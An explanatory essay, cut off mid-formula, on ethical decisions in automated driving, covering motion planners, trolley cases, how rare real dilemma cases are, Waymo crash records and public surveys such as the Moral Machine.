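# Ethical decisions in automated driving: unavoidable harm, moral rules and driving norms

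## How a self-driving car chooses a manoeuvre, and where trolley cases come from

A self-driving car carries out the whole driving task without a human driver, at least under specified conditions. Engineers call the hardware and software that do this an automated driving system. Like any driver, such a system will sometimes be unable to avoid a collision. Occasionally it will face a dilemma case, in which every available manoeuvre would harm someone and different manoeuvres would harm different people. For example, braking in a straight line might hit a pedestrian, while swerving might hit a cyclist.

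Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about what the car should do in a dilemma case, and much of their argument draws on thought experiments about runaway trams, which predate the cars by decades. Whether these thought experiments help depends on how the cars work and what the experiments were designed for.

### Levels of automation and services on the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts vehicles into six levels of automation. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while the human still watches the road. A Level 3 system drives and watches the road itself, but a human must take over when it signals. A Level 4 system needs no human backup within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather its makers designed it for. Level 5 would remove that limit,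 but no company offers it. The term "automated driving system" covers Level 3 and above. The moral question is sharpest from Level 4 up, where the passenger may be asleep and the software alone controls the car in the last second before a crash.

Driverless (Level 4) taxis are now routine in some cities. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). At the start of that month, the company was adding Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its service to 14 cities according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Las Vegas followed by the middle of the month, but Waymo still had no permit for the London service it had planned for September, according to *Waymo opens driverless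 rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026).

Chinese companies run the other large fleets. *小马智行* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in July. Baidu's Apollo Go carries passengers with nobody at the wheel in Shenzhen and Dubai, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), and its 30 cities include some where it is only testing. In Europe, Pony.ai opened a commercial service in Zagreb in April and began fully driverless trips there for invited passengers in September, according to *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (每经网, 2026).

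The expansion has had setbacks. In November 2026 Waymo issued two recalls because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Each recall apparently covered its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew freeway trips nationwide, shrinking what SAE calls its operational design domain.

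### From sensor readings to a manoeuvre

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h along a narrow two-way street. A cyclist is ahead in its lane, and a van is coming the other way.

The car's software merges readings from its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a single estimate of where objects are and how fast they are moving. A classifier then labels each object, for example as a cyclist, a van or a parked car, usually with a probability. Because cyclists and vans move differently, the software uses these labels to predict several ways each object might move next. A cyclist will probably keep going straight, but she might swing out around a drain cover.

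The motion planner then generates many candidate paths for the next few seconds, each a list of positions and speeds. It scores them and picks one, which other software turns into steering and braking. This cycle repeats many times a second, so the car follows only the start of each path before a new one replaces it.

An error early in this chain undermines every later step. In 2018 an experimental Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona, the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian (Nyholm 2023, *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*). US federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. It kept changing her label between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never predicted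 her path correctly. An instruction to protect pedestrians would have made no difference, because the software never identified her as one.

### Hard constraints and costs

A planner with written rules scores paths in two ways. A hard constraint is a condition that no chosen path may break, such as "do not occupy the same space as another vehicle". A cost is a quantity that the planner tries to keep low and may trade against others: delay, harsh braking, closeness to a cyclist. Each cost has a weight, and the planner looks for the path *x* with the lowest total

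J(x) = w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + … + wₙcₙ(x)

among the paths that satisfy every hard constraint. Here the *c* terms are the costs of the path and the *w* terms are their weights.

In this example, the car behind the cyclist has three candidate paths. The numbers are invented, and a real planner would use many more terms. Closeness has a weight of 2, while delay (in seconds) and braking each have a weight of 1.

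| Candidate path | Hard constraint: no overlap with the van | Closeness | Delay | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down and stay behind the cyclist | Satisfied | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | Satisfied | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Swing wide across the centre line | Broken | – | – | – | Discarded |

The car first rules out the wide overtake, however quick or smooth it might be. Of the remaining paths, staying behind the cyclist has the lower total, so the car slows down. If the weight on closeness were 0.5 instead of 2, squeezing past would score 4 and staying behind would still score 7, so the car would squeeze past. Whoever sets that weight is deciding how many seconds of a passenger's time a cyclist's margin of safety is worth. The car may make this trade-off dozens of times a day, though few people would call it a dilemma.

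The engineer could instead make the margin a hard constraint, such as a gap of at least 1.5 metres, so that the planner could not choose a closer pass however much time it saved. But a planner with many hard constraints may find no path that satisfies them all in a crowded street, and stop. Predictions are also uncertain. If there is a one in ten chance that the cyclist swings out, squeezing past would bring the car into her path only in that case, and somebody has to decide how probable such an overlap must be before it counts as breaking the constraint.

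Then suppose the van veers across the centre line, and every candidate path would now hit somebody. A planner that only discards paths has none left. Its designers have broadly two ways to provide for this. They can install a fixed fallback, such as braking as hard as possible in the lane. Or they can attach a very large penalty to breaking the constraint, so that the planner ranks the collisions and picks the one with the lowest total penalty. The second option puts an answer to the dilemma into the code, whether or not anyone saw choosing the penalties as a moral question.

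### Driving models without written rules

An end-to-end driving model replaces most of this chain with a single neural network. Engineers train the network on many hours of recorded human driving, adjusting its parameters until, given the sensor readings from a trip, it produces a path close to the one the driver took. Some developers also train it in simulation, rewarding progress and penalising collisions.

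Such a network will usually leave room for a cyclist, because the drivers in the recordings did. But it has no single number for the gap that an engineer could look up and change. To widen the gap, the developer has to change the training examples or the reward, retrain the network, and test whether its behaviour has changed. Dilemma cases are harder still, because ordinary recordings contain hardly any of them and the network has to extrapolate from ordinary traffic.

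The two designs can also be combined, with a learned network proposing a path and separate written checks rejecting any path that breaks a hard constraint. The difference still matters for ethics, because developers can write a moral instruction directly into a rule-based planner, but in a purely end-to-end model they can only try to teach it through examples or rewards and then check what the network has learned.

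### The tram, the switch and the footbridge

The English philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the runaway tram in 1967, in an essay on abortion. She was examining the doctrine of double effect, under which a person may sometimes cause a harm he foresees but does not intend, although he may not aim at the same harm as a means to a good end. Foot's tram driver can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on the first track and one man on the second, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can save five hostages from rioters by framing and executing an innocent man. Each would sacrifice one life to save five, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and are appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

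Foot herself explained the cases by distinguishing the duty not to kill from the duty to bring aid. The driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so two duties not to kill conflict, and he should kill fewer people. The judge would be killing one man to stop other people from killing five, which sets the duty not to kill against the duty to bring aid, and Foot held that the duty not to kill is generally stronger.

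Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, gave the puzzle its name in 1976, and her cases made Foot's explanation look incomplete. In the bystander case, a person standing by the track can pull a switch to divert the trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. Because he is not driving the trolley, he lets five people die if he does nothing, but he kills nobody, so on Foot's reasoning he should leave the switch alone. Most people think he may pull it. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 68 per cent favoured switching and 8 per cent opposed it. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. This would also kill one person to save five, but most people think it is wrong. Thomson later changed her mind about the bystander case, and argued in 2008 that he may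 not pull the switch.

Each of these stories is a trolley case, an imagined dilemma with known outcomes that philosophers and psychologists use to test moral judgement. Together, the stories raise the trolley problem, which is to explain why some people, using some methods, are morally permitted to kill a smaller number to save a greater number, when other people, using other methods, are not. Nyholm takes this definition from Thomson and from the philosopher Frances Kamm. The case of a surgeon who cuts up one healthy patient to supply organs for five dying ones raises the same problem without a trolley.

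A manufacturer could settle what its vehicles do in one particular trolley case without taking a view on the trolley problem, since the planner only has to output a manoeuvre. Choosing a general rule is harder because the rule applies to other cases too. "Save the greater number" gives the popular answer in the switch case, but it would also justify pushing someone off the footbridge and a surgeon killing one patient to save five others with the organs.

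Three families of moral theory give different answers about sacrificing one person to save five:

- A utilitarian judges an act by its consequences for everyone's welfare, counted equally. Other things being equal, five deaths are worse than one, so the driver and the bystander ought to divert the trolley. The push from the footbridge is right as well, unless it has further bad effects.
- On a duty-based view, some ways of treating people are wrong even when they produce the better outcome. Pushing the man uses his body as a tool, and that is forbidden. Many who hold such a view allow the switch, because the death on the side track plays no part in saving the five, but others object to any deliberate killing of a person who was safe.
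- A social-contract view looks for rules that everyone could accept on fair terms. People who did not know which of the six they would be might well agree to divert the trolley, since that gives each of them five chances in six of surviving. Other contract theorists compare objections one person at a time, and then the one man's complaint is as strong as that of any single member of the five.

As early as 1996, Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance whose makers had to program it in advance either to reach the hospital as fast as possible, even if that meant hitting pedestrians, or never to hit them. In 2009 Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen suggested that driverless trains might face real trolley cases. Nyholm dates press interest to around 2015. Since then writers have produced many variants, such as the tunnel problem, in which the car must hit a child or kill its own passenger. Millions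 of people have also considered such choices in the Moral Machine, an online survey. Most of these examples only loosely resemble the original cases. Nyholm still thinks the comparison is worth making, because even where it fails, working out why shows what matters in a real crash.

A moving car is closer to Foot's driver than to Thomson's bystander, because the vehicle itself will hit someone whichever path it takes. But unlike Foot's driver, who decides on the spot, the people who decide for the car do so months earlier, when they choose weights or training data, with no particular victims in view. They must decide what the car should do when it cannot avoid harming someone. They must also decide whether it needs a moral rule set for this, meaning explicit instructions about whom or what to protect, or can rely on the norms that already govern driving: traffic law, the legal duty to take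 reasonable care, and the shared expectations of competent drivers.

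## Whether cars really face a choice between victims

In 2014 the philosopher Jason Millar described the tunnel problem. A self-driving car is carrying one passenger along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel when a child runs into the road and falls in front of the entrance. The car can carry on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its passenger. Millar asked how the car should react and who should decide. He saw the choice as a kind of end-of-life decision, and doubted that engineers had the moral authority to make it for the passenger. In a reader poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, 64 per cent wanted the car to go straight on and 36 per cent wanted it to swerve, and almost half found the question easy.

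In Millar's story, the car cannot stop and has exactly two options, each of which kills someone. How much effort a manufacturer should put into rules for such a case depends partly on whether a real car will ever face it.

### Four conditions for a dilemma case

A traffic situation is a dilemma case only if it meets four conditions:

1. The car can no longer avoid every collision.
2. At least two manoeuvres are still physically possible.
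3. Those manoeuvres would harm different people.
4. The system can tell all this in time to act on it.

If the first condition fails, the car avoids the crash. If the second fails, it brakes and hits whatever is in front of it, and no rule about victims could change that. The third fails when both paths endanger the same person, or when one of them only damages a parked car. In either case, the planner should take the less harmful path. The fourth condition is easy to overlook. In the tunnel problem, it requires the software to recognise the child as a child, calculate that braking will not be enough, and predict that hitting the wall would kill the passenger. The software in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg detected her more than five seconds before impact but never reached a stable classification of her.

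Trolley cases, as Keeling (2019) describes them in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, also assume that the car has exactly two possible actions and full knowledge of what each will lead to. On the road, the car may have only a rough estimate of who will be hurt and how badly.

### The argument for programming cars in advance

The engineer Noah Goodall gave an early version of the case for taking these situations seriously. Goodall (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, a paper first published in 2014, compares cars with other automated vehicles. Every collision between aircraft is catastrophic, so there is little to choose between one and another. A train can only speed up or slow down. A car can predict several different crashes and steer towards the least damaging, and sometimes it is unclear which that is. The full argument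 runs roughly as follows:

1. Automated cars will sometimes be unable to avoid a collision.
2. In some of those collisions more than one manoeuvre will remain, and the manoeuvres will harm different people.
3. No human will be able to take over in time, so the software will determine what the car does.
4. What the software does at that moment depends on choices its developers made earlier.
5. The developers should therefore decide in advance, on moral grounds, what the car should do in such cases.

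The first premise, that automated cars will sometimes crash, is secure. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), Goodall answers the objection that they never will by distinguishing three situations. Imperfect systems will fail, and software tends to fail suddenly, while hardware often wears out gradually. Perfect systems would still share the road with human drivers, whose behaviour they can only estimate. The problem nearly disappears only where all the vehicles are perfect automated cars, such as on a dedicated freeway. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* points out that pedestrians and animals are also hard to predict, and concludes that developers must program how cars handle accidents.

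The third and fourth premises follow from what a driverless car is. Most of the dispute concerns the second, which is a claim about how often certain things happen on roads. A developer could satisfy the conclusion by choosing, after careful thought, a fixed fallback of braking hard in the lane, which does not involve selecting a victim. For the argument to support a moral rule set, someone must also show that a simple fallback would do worse in enough cases to matter.

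### How much room there is for a choice

A rough calculation shows when a car that cannot stop could still steer around something. Suppose an obstacle appears in the lane ahead. The car takes 0.3 seconds to detect it and respond. It can then brake at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, or move 2 metres to the side with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². At a speed of *v* metres per second, the road it needs is

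stopping: 0.3*v* + *v*² / (2 × 8)

swerving: 0.3*v* + *v* × √(2 × 2 / 5) ≈ 0.3*v* + 0.89*v*

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A sidestep takes about 0.89 seconds at any speed, so the distance the car travels during it grows in proportion to speed. The two distances are equal at 14.3 m/s, or a little over 51 km/h. The response delay adds the same distance to both, so it doesn't change that speed.

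| Speed | Road needed to stop | Road needed to swerve | Stretch in which only a swerve avoids the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7 m | 10 m | None |
| 50 km/h | 16 m | 17 m | None |
| 70 km/h | 29 m | 23 m | 6 m |
| 100 km/h | 57 m | 33 m | 23 m |
| 130 km/h | 92 m | 43 m | 49 m |

At 50 km/h or less, a car with room to swerve also has room to stop. At 100 km/h, it can stop for anything that appears more than 57 metres ahead, and it will hit anything that appears closer than 33 metres. Between those distances, it can avoid the obstacle only by steering. Even then, there is no dilemma unless someone is in the space the car would steer into.

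Millar's tunnel dilemma arises only under very narrow conditions. At 60 km/h, the car needs about 22 metres to stop and 20 to swerve, so it would face a choice only if the child fell within a strip roughly two and a half metres deep.

The calculation assumes that the obstacle is stationary, the road is dry, and the swerving car neither brakes nor has to straighten up. Tyres have limited grip to share between braking and steering, but a car with 8 m/s² of grip in total could accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² and still brake at about 6 m/s². If it did both at once, the speed above which swerving needs less road than stopping would fall to about 38 km/h. However, a car that has just moved 2 metres sideways is still travelling sideways at 16 km/h, towards the kerb or the next lane. If it also has to straighten up, and does not brake, this speed rises to about 73 km/h. If it both brakes and straightens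 up, the speed is about 53 km/h.

A more serious omission is oncoming traffic. Stopping does not help much if a truck has crossed the centre line and is still moving. In the best-known example from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, a heavy truck is heading for a car carrying five people, which might swerve onto a pavement where there is an elderly pedestrian. Such a situation could meet all four conditions at ordinary speeds, and it is probably the most realistic kind of dilemma in the literature.

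*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) argues that in the simpler situations, where only one vehicle is moving, the car should always brake in a straight line. Davnall's generic case is a properly serviced car that will hit something whether it swerves or not, where neither object is a vehicle on the road. Any swerve that begins inside the stopping distance is sharp for the car's speed, so it risks a loss of control. In a place so crowded that every path ends in a collision, an uncontrolled car is much more dangerous than one braking in a predictable line. Swerving would be justified only if the car's sensors could show that hitting the second object was better by enough to outweigh this extra danger, and Davnall doubts that they could supply such detailed information.

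The figures above support Davnall for most cases. If a person appears 45 metres ahead of a car doing 100 km/h, braking in a straight line cuts the speed at impact to about 49 km/h. If the car instead steers around that person without braking and hits someone else, it hits them at 100 km/h. Braking during the swerve would reduce this speed, but steering uses up part of the grip, so the car would still arrive faster than if it had kept straight. Only a large difference between the two collisions, such as five people ahead and one to the side, could make up for the higher speed. But "always" is too strong, because her argument depends on what sensors can detect and how well the car holds the road, and both may improve.

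### Why critics expect few dilemma cases

Engineers have tended to be impatient with the subject. In 2016 Andrew Chatham, who worked on Google's self-driving cars, said that in millions of miles the project had never had to pick between "the baby stroller or the grandmother", according to Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016). Davnall quotes him as also saying that the answer is almost always to "slam on the brakes".

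In 2012 the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith used a trolley case to persuade engineers that a design choice may have no single right answer. In Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015), he complains that the question he heard most often from journalists, regulators and academics was whom the car should kill. He calls such dilemmas relevant but overhyped. He argues that a careful car will mostly avoid them, because so many crashes begin with somebody driving too fast, drunk, tired or distracted. The car also cannot know how many people are in the next vehicle or what condition they are in, so a detailed rule about victims might fail even if everyone agreed on it. Smith would give the car weighted general rules for emergencies, such as slowing down, avoiding people and staying in the lane, and accept that these will sometimes produce the wrong result.

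Johannes Himmelreich's "Never Mind the Trolley" (2018) puts the doubt in a more general form. As Keeling summarises it, a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to be in a dilemma, and a car moving fast enough to be in one is unlikely to have the control to decide anything. The braking figures support the first claim better than the second, since at 100 km/h on a dry road a car has a stretch of more than 20 metres in which it cannot stop but can still steer. Dilemmas in which the car has enough control to choose are still rare, partly because pedestrians and cyclists are mostly on slow streets, and on roads where cars do 100 km/h the possible victims are usually in other vehicles.

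David Twohig, an engineer who used to work for Waymo, goes further than any of them. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports his view that the trolley problem is a myth for self-driving cars, since in theory such a car could never face an accident it cannot prevent. The French magazine commented "Vraiment?" ("Really?"). As reported, Twohig's claim is false, because Waymo's cars have hit people and, by the company's own account, the car could not have prevented at least one of those collisions once the danger had appeared. The headline's claim that cars will never choose who lives and who dies is more defensible, because a car can be unable to prevent a collision and still have no choice between victims.

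A car could perhaps come close to Twohig's ideal by driving slowly enough to be ready for anything. Sütfeld and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, think this is unrealistic in city traffic. A car that guarded against every unlikely event would be so cautious that its owner might switch the system off, and other drivers might take risks to get past it. So developers accept some risk of an unavoidable collision to make the car usable, and choosing how much risk to accept is already a moral decision.

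The usual reply to the objection that such dilemmas are rare is that there are a great many cars. *All things equal*, a 2025 study of experts on autonomous vehicles, points out that people drive billions of miles every year, so life-and-death situations are bound to arise. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. If automated cars drove all of those miles and met one dilemma in every billion, a made-up rate since nobody knows the true one, there would be 3,200 dilemmas a year. An event that no engineer has seen in a test programme could therefore happen several times a day in a national fleet. Cars running the same software would also repeat a developer's poor decision each time.

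### Whether unrealistic cases can still guide design

In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, the psychologist Julian De Freitas and his colleagues conclude that arguments about dilemma cases, which may be extremely rare, are "too contrived to be of practical use" and should not inform engineering or policy. Two members of that group, Anthony and De Freitas (2019), add in *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* that publicity for the dilemmas may be making people distrust the cars. They allow that developers may teach a car to prioritize detecting and avoiding pedestrians over parked cars, which they see as an ethical choice, but one that matches how people learn to drive.

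Keeling thinks it is a mistake to conclude that trolley cases are irrelevant because they will not happen. That conclusion needs the further premise that a case can be relevant to a car's design only if the car will actually face it. He compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which describes particles that take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, yet the law predicts quite well how real gases behave. Trolley cases similarly leave out complications to show which features of an action affect whether it is permissible.

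Keeling's own example involves a motorcyclist who is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car could brake, letting the motorcyclist slide into the crowd and kill several people, or it could accelerate into him, killing him but deflecting the skid. If reducing harm were all that mattered, the car would have to hit him. Most people would surely think it is allowed to brake. Keeling concludes that the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters on the road too, and that De Freitas's group are wrong to treat harm as the only thing that counts.

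The motorcyclist example rules out a simple instruction to minimise total harm, though perhaps it doesn't work against the people Keeling aims it at. They wrote that avoiding harm is the *main safety goal* of any driver, which doesn't mean that nothing else affects what a driver may do. A developer who was considering an instruction to minimise total harm would still learn from the example, even if no motorcyclist ever skids in quite that way.

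Nyholm and Smids had a different complaint, which they published in 2016. They accepted that cars would need some way of handling accidents, but thought the trolley problem a poor guide to it, for three reasons:

- **Who decides.** One person at a switch has seconds to act and only himself to consult. For cars, many people have a say, including manufacturers, regulators and buyers, and they have months or years to reach a decision.
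- **Responsibility.** Trolley cases tell the reader to ignore how everyone came to be on the track. After a real crash, it matters a great deal who was speeding, who stepped out against a red light, and who owed whom protection.
- **Certainty.** The trolley will definitely kill the five or the one. A car has only probabilities, and Nyholm and Smids argue that reasoning about risk is a different kind of thing from reasoning about known outcomes.

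In later work, Goodall similarly worried that the trolley problem would become the only ethical question the public associated with automated cars. He recommended risk management, which weighs how likely each harm is as well as how bad. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* adds that the car makes a series of decisions, each under uncertainty, rather than a single one. A planner that updates its plan many times a second can brake first and decide whether to steer once it has a better view.

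Keeling replies to the point about responsibility that a trolley case need not supply the whole answer. If it shows that letting someone die is morally different from killing them, he argues, that remains true when other considerations, such as fault, are added. This inference is not entirely safe, because one consideration can change how much another matters. Steering towards a bystander seems much worse when the person in the road caused the danger by ignoring a red light than when a falling tree caused it. A designer who used only cases without fault to decide how much weight to give "not killing a bystander" might therefore choose the wrong weight for cases where someone is at fault.

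On certainty his answer is stronger. In the standard theory of decisions under risk, the car considers several ways the world might be, gives each a probability, and picks the action with the highest expected value:

expected value of an action = Σ (probability of each possible world) × (value of the outcome in that world)

Sensors and predictions supply the probability of each outcome but not its moral value, and Keeling holds that trolley cases help to set that value. Suppose braking carries a 20 per cent chance of killing a person who ran into the road, and swerving carries a 10 per cent chance of killing somebody on the pavement. The car should swerve if both deaths count equally, but brake if killing the uninvolved person on the pavement is more than twice as bad. A developer who uses this method therefore has to answer a moral question of the kind that trolley cases raise.

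Davnall doesn't separate setting values from calculating risks so neatly. She draws on Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, who holds that how much danger we may impose on one person to save another is itself a moral question, so calculation alone can't answer it once the values are fixed. She borrows the example of a city deciding whether to build a sports stadium. Construction might kill a worker, so the city has to decide how much to spend on safety to make the remaining risk acceptable. Nobody sensible would describe this as weighing one life against some entertainment. A car maker faces much the same kind of decision when it sets a speed for a street full of parked cars.

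The realism of trolley cases does not settle the matter by itself. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* fairly argues that critics must say exactly which differences between trolley cases and crashes prevent us from drawing conclusions about one from the other. Nyholm and Smids do say, and fault and risk are both good candidates. Keeling shows that trolley cases can still test a proposed principle and expose a bad one. That makes them useful to designers, but it gives no reason to think that the car itself needs instructions for choosing between a child and a passenger.

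### The record of real collisions

No study of crash records seems to have counted dilemma cases. The closest is *Leveraging the GIDAS Database for the Criticality Analysis of Automated Driving Systems*, which searches a representative database of German accidents for factors that might make a situation more critical for an automated system. It measures how often those factors were present, not whether the driver had another manoeuvre available that would have hurt somebody else. Crash records are poorly suited to identifying dilemma cases because they describe the collision that happened, but not the one that another manoeuvre would have caused.

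The largest body of evidence on driverless cars comes from the company with the most to gain from it. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, and compares its crashes with what human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. By its count there were 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, which works out at about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The figures for crashes with any reported injury are less extreme but rest on larger numbers:

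| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

Waymo does not say how many of these crashes involved a choice of victim, but the counts give an upper limit. Seven injury crashes with pedestrians in 271 million miles is about one every 39 million miles. Even if all seven had been dilemma cases, which is very unlikely, the average American driver would have to drive for thousands of years to encounter one. Many of the front-to-rear crashes also involved no such choice, because the automated car was hit from behind. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* found that the most common accident between September 2014 and March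 2017 was a conventional vehicle running into the back of the automated one.

The comparison with human drivers has limits. The human figures come from police reports, which miss many crashes, and Waymo corrects for this only in the any-injury category. Outside researchers can check the counts, though, because the company publishes the underlying data and must report its crashes to the federal regulator. Its cars keep to pre-mapped urban roads, as Quartz (2026) notes, and none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where a car has the most room to choose, according to the braking figures. Deaths are too rare to say much about. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) gives the American average in 2024 as 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so average drivers would have had only about three over Waymo's total mileage.

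Reports of individual collisions need checking before they are used as evidence. On 27 June 2026 a Waymo car hit a motorcyclist on the Old Kent Road in London while turning right out of a queue of traffic. The motorcyclist could stand and walk afterwards, but people shared a photograph of the scene online as proof that self-driving cars are dangerous. Waymo told the journalist James O'Malley that one of its staff was driving the car manually at the time. O'Malley (2026), in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style ...*, adds that the car had been driving itself until it stopped in the queue, where the human took over and pulled out. The collision is therefore not evidence of how an automated system behaves in an emergency.

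On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car under software control hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the road between that vehicle and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her with the right side of its front. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

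The car did not face a choice between victims, so a set of moral rules would have made no difference. On the figures used above, a car travelling at 17 mph needs about 9 metres of road to move 2 metres sideways, compared with 6 metres to stop. The queue of vehicles was on the left, and the girl was running towards the kerb on the right.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the initial speed and the braking, but gives no speed at impact. The comparison also assumes that both drivers start at 17 mph, though a careful human who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars at school drop-off time might have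 been driving more slowly.

NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at that hour. The car was well within the 25 mph limit, but it had left a 15 mph zone only about 12 metres earlier. If it responded in 0.3 seconds and braked at 8 m/s², both of which are guesses, the 6 mph impact implies that the girl appeared about 5.4 metres ahead. Under the same assumptions, a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped in 4.8 metres, before reaching her.

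## What people say the car should do

Researchers ask people about imagined crashes because real ones very rarely involve a choice between victims. A manufacturer might use the answers to predict which cars the public will accept. A regulator might treat them as evidence of what a car ought to do, but that inference is much harder to justify.

### Approving of a sacrifice, but not buying the car

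Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys with just over 1,900 Americans in total for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), which *Science* published in 2016. Most later research has followed the same pattern. Participants earned 25 cents each on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They read about a car that could save pedestrians only by killing its passenger or, in some versions, a passer-by.

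Seventy-six per cent of participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its one passenger if this would save ten pedestrians, but only 23 per cent approved if it would save just one. Participants who imagined a family member beside them in the car approved less strongly, but on average they still rated the sacrifice as the more moral choice.

Participants' answers changed when researchers asked what they would buy. On a scale up to 100, the median likelihood of buying a car was 50 if it always protected its passengers and 19 if it would sacrifice the participant and a relative to save more people. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as one they would buy.

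Economists and psychologists call this pattern a social dilemma. Someone who is sometimes a passenger and sometimes a pedestrian is safer overall if every car spares the ten, and safer still if their own car protects them while all the others spare the ten. If all buyers reason this way, nobody buys the car they want everyone else to have.

A government could end the free-riding by making the passenger-sacrificing program compulsory, but participants disliked that too. Their average agreement with legal enforcement was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that the law might cause more deaths than it prevented, because it could delay a technology that prevents ordinary crashes.

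Rough arithmetic supports them. At the 2024 American rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, 3.2 trillion miles of driving lead to about 38,000 deaths a year. Suppose automated cars would halve that number, and the law would save one extra life in each of 3,200 dilemmas a year, the invented figure used earlier. If the law delayed the cars by one year, about 19,000 more people would die, and the law would take about six years to save that many. It would take longer if dilemmas were rarer.

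However, participants in 2015 were imagining a product that nobody could buy. Most people who ride in driverless cars today are in taxis, and the operator decides how the whole fleet behaves. People who are reluctant to buy a car programmed a certain way may still be willing to take a ten-minute ride in one.

People's survey answers may also differ from what they do at the wheel. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, therefore had participants drive a virtual car. Participants generally spared as many people as they could, and having to sacrifice themselves to do so made only a limited difference. But as in a survey, nobody was in real danger, so they might act differently on the road.

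### The Moral Machine

In June 2016, a team that included Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan put a game online. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million of the players' decisions, made by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

A visitor to the site saw two side-by-side pictures of a driverless car whose brakes had failed. In one example, the car could stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. A button brought up a written description. The question was "What should the self-driving car do?" and the visitor answered by clicking on one of the pictures, with no third option.

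Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 tested each of six attributes twice: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, young or old, fit or less fit, higher or lower social status, and women or men. The software also randomly varied three more attributes in those 12 dilemmas: whether the car had to swerve to save a given group, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The nine attributes together allowed about 26 million possible dilemmas.

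The researchers measured each attribute by its average marginal component effect. For age this is

effect of age = Pr(spared, if young) − Pr(spared, if old)

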